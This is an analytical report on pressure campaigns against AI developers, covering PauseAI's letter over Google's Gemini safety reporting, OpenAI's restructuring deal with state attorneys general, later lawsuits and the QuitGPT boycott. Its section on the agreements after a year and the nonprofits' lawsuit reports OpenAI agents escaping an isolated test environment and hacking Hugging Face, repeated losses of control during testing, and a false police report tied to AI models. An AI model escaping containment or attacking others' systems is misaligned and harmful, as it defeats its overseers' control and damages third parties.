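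The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. It had eight pages by TIME's count, with a brief section on safety and nothing about outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

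On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office. On 29 August its British branch published an open letter to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, which 60 parliamentarians had signed. They asked Google to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for its future safety reports;
- name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, and say when they did so.

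Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Google also named three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release, so AISI's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

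### Did Google break its promise?

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, accuses Google of violating the spirit of clause I of the Seoul commitments and explicitly violating clause VIII.

Under clause I, companies assess a model's risks "before deploying" it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it ran its own tests before release, but outsiders cannot check this. A late report might mean that Google had finished testing but not written up the results, or that it had not finished testing. The words "as appropriate" give companies a lot of freedom over outside testers. The clause mentions companies' "home governments", but AGORA's copy of the text defines these by the location of a company's headquarters, so Google's is the United States. Google therefore did not specifically promise in Seoul to show AISI its models before release.

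Four AI developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to allow testing of their systems before release, but three of them had not given AISI pre-release access by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Google also seems to have defined "deploying" in its own favour. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the fullest access Google gave any outside tester was to a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 6 May. By then the public had been using the model for six weeks. If Google counted this as pre-deployment testing, it did not consider the March release a deployment.

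The charge under clause VIII is stronger. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help assess their models' risks. Google could have satisfied this by saying that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Instead, it did not mention outside testers in the first card, did not name them in the second and did not answer a direct question about governments. Clause VII lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information, but naming a government institute is unlikely to do either. In Google's defence, clause VIII sets no deadline and does not clearly require a company to name every tester. On a very lenient reading, Google complied when its spokesperson answered TIME five months after the release.

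The most publicised complaint, that the report was late, is the hardest to tie to a clause in the Seoul text. The signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations, but they did not say when. Most people would expect a safety report to come out with the model, since that is when users need it. The letter's first two requests would have gone beyond this promise by adding a definition and a deadline that the Seoul text lacks, although PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the group's request as "just that Google honour the promises they've already made".

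Requiring the report on launch day may rush the people doing the tests, and it doesn't cover the earlier period when only the company's own staff are using the model, which can already be dangerous. An extra month might produce better reports. But Google said it had run its tests before the release, so it should have had little left to do except write up the results.

### Why PauseAI chose Google

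Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their promises too, and that the group focused on Google because it was nearby. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is Californian. PauseAI's volunteers could email their own members of parliament (MPs) and ask them to sign. MPs have more reason than Google to respond to the volunteers, who are their constituents.

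The phrase "60 parliamentarians" makes the result sound more impressive than it was. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, but only 14 are MPs. Another 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and 22 are peers or bishops, who have no constituents. Some of the peers brought expertise or standing, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights.

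The signatories could not force Google to act, but they could press the government for a law. Before the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation. Miller said that voluntary commitments "are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". A refusal by Google would therefore strengthen PauseAI's argument for a law.

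One objection is that other companies published less. In late August, xAI still had not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. The Future of Life Institute later found that xAI reported using outside testers but did not name them, and that Meta did not mention any. OpenAI released its Deep Research report 22 days late and published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model.

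PauseAI could answer that a company with a good reputation has more to lose. Hassabis has warned for years that AI could cause catastrophes, so a missing report embarrasses him more than it would a company people already consider careless. In the decision rule given earlier, Google faces a larger penalty (R) for the same broken promise. RAN reasoned similarly when it chose Ford over General Motors.

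This is a good reason to start with Google, but it doesn't justify targeting only Google. If campaigners mostly pursue companies that claim to care about safety, other companies learn that they can avoid pressure by not making the claim.

### The next four releases

Google's reporting has improved since March 2025, though the record has gaps:

| Model | Safety report on launch day? | Outside testers named? | Outside testing before release? |
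|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | No, a short card after 22 days | Five months later, to a journalist | Not by AISI; unclear for the others |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Apparently, a model card | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Yes | Some, in a blog post in December | Yes, on an earlier version |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Unclear, though a card exists | Unclear | Unclear |
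| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Not at the limited launch; a full report in October | Unclear | The US government had access before the public did; unclear for the others |

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day Google began offering the model to subscribers. Prompt reporting mattered more for this model than for its predecessor because Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the company's danger threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google needed further analysis to conclude that it had not.

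Google published Gemini 3 Pro's model card and safety results with the model, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted with approval. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside groups tested a similar earlier version, and their findings informed Google's judgement that the model had not reached any of its danger thresholds. This is close to what clause I describes. Mowshowitz complained that Google still did not name the testers. On 11 December, Isaac and Larter (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. Google had given TIME the same three names. Isaac and Larter also announced a wider research agreement with AISI, but did not say whether AISI had tested Gemini 3 Pro before release.

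Much less is known about Gemini 3.1 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* shows that Google published a card, but not when it did or whether the card named any testers.

Argon again raises the question of what counts as deployment. On 30 September 2026 Google gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. It published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach on 13 October. Under the definition in PauseAI's letter, Google had not deployed Argon in September, because the public could not use it. The report therefore met the letter's standard if it came out no later than the public release. The report is 217 pages long, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks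 and manipulation.

### How much of this PauseAI caused

The letter's clearest effect was on what Google told TIME. In April, Google had not answered Fortune's questions about government testers. In August, after PauseAI shared the letter with TIME, a Google spokesperson gave that information and named three other testers. The concession was small, but it closely followed the campaign and addressed one of its requests.

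It is harder to credit PauseAI with the faster reports. The Deep Think card came out four weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have sped it up. The June protest could have, but so could the critical press coverage in April. Google had already published the first card and the 17-page addition before the protest. PauseAI had also campaigned over an unusually poor release, so the next one was likely to look better whatever the group did.

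New rules may also have influenced Google. In the summer of 2025, it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which normally requires companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google discusses whether outside testing had exposed flaws in its assessment of "systemic risk". This is the code's term, which suggests that Google wrote the report partly with the code in mind.

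By the time of Argon, the US government had set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, and Google was taking part, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google said it reported more fully on Argon because the rapid advance of AI capabilities called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

PauseAI sent its letter only to Google and did not target xAI, so xAI offers a rough comparison. In April 2026 xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Companies can evidently start reporting more without a PauseAI letter. But xAI had critics of its own, so the comparison does not show that Google would have improved as much without the letter.

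Google's practice has improved more than its commitments have. There is no sign that it has adopted the letter's definition of deployment or published a timetable for future reports, so it could release its next model without a report and miss no stated deadline.

Google may also have less control than before over when British testers see its models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after an American review. The next month the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But he admitted that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" cannot assume that such access will last.

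## OpenAI's restructuring: pressure through state attorneys general

In 2025 several groups fought OpenAI's plan to free its business from nonprofit control. They could appeal to two state attorneys general who had the power to block the plan, whereas PauseAI could embarrass Google but not stop it from releasing a model.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn and kept the nonprofit in charge. In December 2024 it announced that a new public benefit corporation would run the business. Such a corporation is for-profit, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep a stake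 and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

### Why two officials could block the plan

In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Either official could take the nonprofit to court if it gave up control of a valuable company for too little.

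OpenAI was also in a hurry. Its investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. The damage from refusing (D in the decision rule given earlier) was therefore very large, whether or not anybody stopped using ChatGPT.

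Campaigners cannot easily use this method on other AI developers. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls.

### From the letters to the agreements

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion, and coordinated it with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Campaigners sent their main letters in April 2025. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, sent an open letter to both attorneys general.

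On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told Bonta that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" and echoed the arguments of competitors who would gain from OpenAI's downfall. It promised that the nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time.

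Critics were not satisfied, because choosing a company's directors gives less control than managing the company, and because OpenAI still planned to remove the caps on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. In June The Midas Project, which had earlier campaigned against Cognition, helped publish the OpenAI Files. These included a section on directors' conflicts of interest, which Not For Private Gain later cited when it questioned the board's independence. In September Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked both attorneys general to reject the revised plan.

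At the end of October 2025, Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead, each in return for a list of commitments. Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI, and Jennings issued a statement that she did not object.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The main safety terms come from the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement, which overlap heavily. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) identifies several of the weak points.

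| Safety term | What makes it binding | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | Both agreements and the company's certificate of incorporation | Does not clearly cover other decisions, such as lobbying |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Both agreements, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company | An unpublished document from 2024 defines some of its powers |
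| The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second nonprofit director must also stay off it | Both agreements | All the other directors may sit on both boards |
| The company adopts OpenAI's Charter, with its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, and to help it | Both agreements, but not the certificate of incorporation | The promise itself may not be enforceable |
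| OpenAI will keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others | California's agreement | Sets no standard |
| OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the company changes hands or changes its mission | Both agreements | Gives the attorneys general a warning, not an explicit veto |

Nearly all of these terms are legally binding on OpenAI, unlike the Seoul commitments. Disputes under California's agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware's terms were the conditions of Jennings's decision not to object, so breaking them could lead her to sue. But the term on teenagers requires very little, because almost any safety measure would satisfy it. The campaigners are not parties to either agreement, so if they think OpenAI has broken one, they must persuade an attorney general to act.

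Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit lost its rights to govern AGI and to collect all profits above the caps. It received a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion, while press reports in January 2025 had put the likely stake at $30 billion. Much of that difference reflects OpenAI's rising value, because $30 billion was already between 9 and 19 per cent of the company. OpenAI has not published enough about the old caps to show whether the nonprofit gained overall.

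The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, thought the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the boards supports his view. The nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves, since all but one also sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect.

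### How much the campaign contributed

The campaign did not start the official inquiries. Jennings was already investigating before OpenAI published its plan, and her office attributes the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI credits both offices, its own deliberation and its talks with civic leaders. Each party has a reason to give its account, since officials like to take credit for concessions and a company would rather appear to have listened to civic leaders than to have given in to its critics.

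Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, had a separate lawsuit pending against it in May 2025 that raised some of the same arguments as the petition. His unsolicited takeover bid may also have influenced the outcome. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers, possibly to fend off the bid, as Not For Private Gain itself points out. OpenAI was thus considering part of its May concession two months before the April letters, for a reason unrelated to charity law.

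The campaigners can more plausibly claim credit for some of the terms agreed between May and October. They said the final structure addressed many of the concerns in their letter of 12 May, "though far from all". Jennings had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and could have arrived at the same demands without the letters. But the letters gave the two attorneys general's offices a detailed list of what to ask for, from people who knew the company, and someone there probably used it.

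Two weeks before the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured Bonta that the company would stay in California and expand there, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The agreement opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first term concerns the location of OpenAI's headquarters. The prospect of these benefits to the state may have made Bonta more willing to approve the plan, which would help explain why the campaigners did not get more.

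The campaign probably improved the result, but the attorneys general were probably essential to it because they could block the restructuring. Without them, the letters would have been just more complaints for OpenAI to answer.

### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents or testimony. They included The Midas Project, whose director, Tyler Johnston, discusses the subpoena in Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, and Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin was one of the people behind Not For Private Gain. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit and said it wanted to know whether he was funding its critics. Both groups denied that he was.

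OpenAI had voiced the same suspicion in its May letter to Bonta, where it wrote that powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative". OpenAI is entitled to ask whether Musk, who is suing it, is also paying for a campaign against it, but The Midas Project relies mostly on volunteers, and a subpoena takes up a small group's time and money even if the group has nothing to hide. In the decision rule, a counter-attack like this works by lowering p, the chance that a threatened campaign goes ahead, because groups that fear legal bills may stay quiet.

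It does not seem to have silenced these two. Johnston talked about it on the institute's podcast, and Calvin signed the November 2025 statement that listed what campaigners would watch for in the new structure. Any groups that decided not to criticise OpenAI would be much harder to find.

### The agreements after a year

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November Bonta, whose office had signed the agreement a year earlier, sued OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that his suit also names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit meant to guard OpenAI's mission. His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has not answered detailed questions about these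 incidents.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

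News reports describe the case as resting on California's consumer protection and public nuisance laws, not on a breach of the 2025 agreement. The agreement may not have helped much here, because its most concrete safety power is to halt a release, and the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The Safety and Security Committee also oversees model development, so it could have demanded better test environments, but the agreement did not require it to.

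### Four nonprofits ask a court to stop AI development

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, a children's online safety group. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing and releasing more advanced models, a far bigger request than Bonta's.

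Their case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which despite its name covers unlawful and unfair business practices generally. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
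- releasing systems that hack other people's computers;
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or property. According to Boston 25 News, the plaintiffs say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers.

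Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants' own executives. They quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes very badly. These are predictions about a whole technology, and a judge will want to know what each company did. The evidence is stronger against some defendants than others. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and four other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The news stories it cites for those four attribute them to models made by OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google and Meta can argue that they should not have to stop work because of their competitors' accidents.

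Matthew Platkin, the plaintiffs' lawyer and a former attorney general of New Jersey, argues that releasing products known to be "unsafe in any respect" is "patently illegal", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. Read literally, that standard would outlaw cars and kitchen knives. He needs a narrower argument, probably that these companies cannot control what they sell and that the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. He must also persuade a state judge to halt an industry when neither Congress nor California's legislature has chosen to do so.

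Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a reply and no judge had ruled.

### What the lawsuits suggest about voluntary promises

The nonprofits say in their complaint that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". Public Citizen had already opposed the 2025 deal, so the complaint is hardly a change of position for it. Tyler Whitmer's involvement is better evidence of lost confidence. In November 2025 he signed Not For Private Gain's statement, which welcomed the new safety terms and expressed hope that OpenAI's conduct would show that its critics' fears were unnecessary. A year later he was one of the lawyers asking a court to stop OpenAI and its competitors from developing more advanced models.

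In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request is still pending. In October, eight states sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. They also want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but the timing doesn't show that the filing caused the pause.

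Public promises can still matter in these cases because lawyers can compare them with a company's conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive, and he could not make that accusation if OpenAI had given none. If he wins, every AI developer will face a higher penalty for breaking a voluntary promise (R in the decision rule) and a stronger incentive to promise less.

Promises that companies make together carry a different legal risk. Anthropic defends dropping its pledge to pause partly by arguing that one company stopping alone does little good. But when the leading developers publicly agreed in 2026 to "pace the frontier", they were sued. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California filed suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition.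 A law requiring them all to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because they would be obeying the state rather than making a deal with each other.

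## The QuitGPT boycott of OpenAI

QuitGPT, which began in early 2026, is probably the largest consumer boycott of an AI developer so far. It asks people to stop using ChatGPT and cancel any subscription. It started as a protest against political donations but grew fastest at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI changed part of that deal within three days, and in June its president told staff that he had no plans to make the second $25 million political donation he had pledged. The boycotters can claim some credit for both decisions, though OpenAI's own staff probably deserve more.

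### Donations and the immigration agency

The organisers describe themselves on their website as "democracy activists" who worry that AI companies are helping authoritarianism grow in the United States. Some are anonymous, according to QuitGPT. They spread the campaign through Reddit, Instagram and their own sites. VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) names the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman as one of the campaign's driving forces. The boycott was separate from the campaign by users who wanted OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, an older model.

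The organisers' main grievance was a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, made in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The gift made up about a quarter of the $102 million MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* notes that Brockman's largest previous donation had been $5,400, to Hillary Clinton. The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) screened job applicants' CVs with a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

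QuitGPT's organizers promised to stop pushing the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to end all donations to Trump, Republicans and the industry's super PAC. Oddly, the demand was aimed at individuals, which let OpenAI reply that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. It also didn't mention the ICE tool, so OpenAI could have met the demand in full and kept powering the tool. But outsiders could check much of the executives' compliance, because super PACs must disclose their donors.

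ChatGPT was a sensible target, and close to Baron's ideal one, because it was the best-known chatbot and its users tended to be young and progressive and could replace it in minutes. The organisers told Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, that one of their first Instagram posts had 20 million views. In the same interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, they quoted Bregman's view that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy.

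### Three days at the end of February

In late February Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude, its AI model. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Earlier that week it had dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development. The talks collapsed on 27 February, and the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that OpenAI announced within hours that it would take Anthropic's place.

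QuitGPT now had a much bigger grievance. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), it accused OpenAI's Sam Altman of accepting a "corrupt deal" that permitted killer robots and mass surveillance. On Saturday 28 February, American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent from the previous day, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store the same day.

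On Monday 2 March, Altman posted on X a memo he had already sent to staff, announcing that OpenAI would amend the contract, as Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports. About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters the next day. By then OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

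### What changed in the contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gives extracts from both versions:

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
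| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The ban covers deliberate tracking that uses such data |
| Intelligence work | Must comply with surveillance law | The department affirms that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change |

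The line about bought data is probably the most valuable addition. Data brokers sell data such as records of people's movements, and an agency may be able to legally buy data that it would need a warrant to collect itself. An AI model could quickly search millions of these records, which would take a person months. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways that AI could enable legal surveillance. He thought the new wording dealt with this, but added that the world should not have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies for its safety.

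Other critics thought the new wording still had gaps. A ban on "intentional" surveillance may not cover Americans whose messages the military collects while watching foreigners. A court could read "consistent with applicable laws" to mean either that the ban fits existing law or that it covers only what the law already forbids, in which case it adds little. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had raised more doubts about what it would do for the government.

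The weapons clause depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI says this doesn't matter because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, but the only policy with a version date in the published extracts is a January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI also relies on practical safeguards. It supplies the models only through the cloud, where it can run its own checks, and not on devices such as drones. OpenAI staff with security clearance will monitor how the military uses the models. Outsiders can't inspect these safeguards, just as they can't see which Rekognition features a police force uses.

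### How many people quit

QuitGPT claimed 700,000 participants in February, while Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* put the number of sign-ups in the tens of thousands. It claimed 1.5 million by 2 March, 2.5 million within about another week, and later 4.5 million. None of these is a count of people who stopped using ChatGPT. Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal* (2026) explains that the 1.5 million included people who shared a post or registered on the site. Someone who had never used ChatGPT could therefore count as a boycotter, and several people at the March protest said they didn't need to quit because they already used Claude.

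The reported number of cancellations varies widely. MediaPost wrote that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions, but 1.5 million was also QuitGPT's earlier total for every kind of action, so somebody may have confused the two. The organisers later told Psst.org that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. They did not say how they knew, and Psst.org did not verify the figure. The lower figure is still the better one to use, because campaigners have little reason to underestimate their own success.

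Even so, 200,000 cancellations would hardly have affected OpenAI's revenue. If each person had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* puts the company's annualised revenue at $25 billion by the end of February, up from $21.4 billion two months earlier. The loss would have been about 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and at that rate of growth OpenAI would have made it up in less than a day. Making up the loss from 1.5 million cancellations would have taken about six days.

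The organisers also said the cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. The company's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so nobody could have observed such a fall.

The rise in uninstalls is evidence that people were angry, but its scale is unclear because *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), Sensor Tower's account of the data, does not give the usual number of uninstalls. If one American user in 1,000 deleted the app on a normal day (an invented figure), a rise of 295 per cent would mean that about four in 1,000 did so. Deletions stayed high for at least four days, averaging three times their usual level. But the number of Americans using the app on the Sunday was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. Visits to the website fell more, by 17 per cent. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3 per cent on the Monday.

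Claude's success partly reflected its small audience. It had ranked 124th in the App Store a month before, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger. If one in 1,000 ChatGPT users had moved to Claude, ChatGPT's audience would barely have changed, while Claude's would have grown by 6 per cent. App Store rankings also reflect new downloads, and many people already had ChatGPT on their phones.

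About 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in March, and about 1.2 billion in September. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but even all 4.5 million claimed participants would be only half a per cent of the March total. Most users pay nothing. When one of them leaves, OpenAI saves computing costs but loses a possible subscriber and someone to show adverts to.

Institutions may be a better target than individual subscribers. The organisers say one person at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over a million dollars a year. That contract would bring in about as much as 4,000 subscribers paying $20 a month. The New Arab reports that students elsewhere have started similar petitions.

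### Why OpenAI amended the deal

OpenAI changed the contract before it could have known how many subscribers it would lose permanently. But its executives could see the deletions and the App Store rankings, and a company hoping to go public would not want to appear to be losing users. Fear of lasting losses could have influenced them even if the actual losses were small. The organisers add that Altman later told staff he had handled the deal badly.

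But the amendment does not look like an attempt to satisfy QuitGPT. The campaign complained loudly about killer robots, but the weapons clause stayed the same. It had also asked for an end to political donations, which the amendment did not address. The main change, on bought data, answered the kind of fairly technical objection that lawyers, journalists and OpenAI's own researchers were raising. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Pentagon may have refused to give way on weapons.

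Altman explained the change to staff before he told the public, which suggests that they mattered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the original terms because it "cared about placating employees". He was a competitor in a quarrel, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date. If he was right, OpenAI was already considering its staff before users began deleting the app.

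Anthropic's refusal was probably essential to the boycott. Few people read defence contracts, but OpenAI's became a scandal because Anthropic had just turned down similar terms, despite serious consequences for itself. Reporters could easily compare the two companies, and angry users could switch to Anthropic. OpenAI evidently felt pressure from the comparison, because it claimed that its deal had more guardrails than any previous one, "including Anthropic's".

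According to OpenAI, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. If that is true, the concession also required little of either side. In the decision rule, C was small and the threatened damage D had suddenly become large, as it had for Amazon in June 2020. Users, staff and the press all pushed in the same direction within three days, so nobody can separate their effects with confidence. Most likely, Anthropic's example caused the uproar, users made it urgent, and staff and outside experts influenced what OpenAI changed.

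### Brockman's second $25 million

The Brockmans had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour the AI industry and opposes many who want stricter rules. They had pledged another $25 million for 2026. In February Leading the Future said this money would arrive by the end of March, but it had not arrived by the end of June.

OpenAI's staff had been complaining, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify its links with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC and that its employees' donations were their own affair. But Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and the head of an affiliated nonprofit told Transformer that OpenAI was one of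 his funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this.

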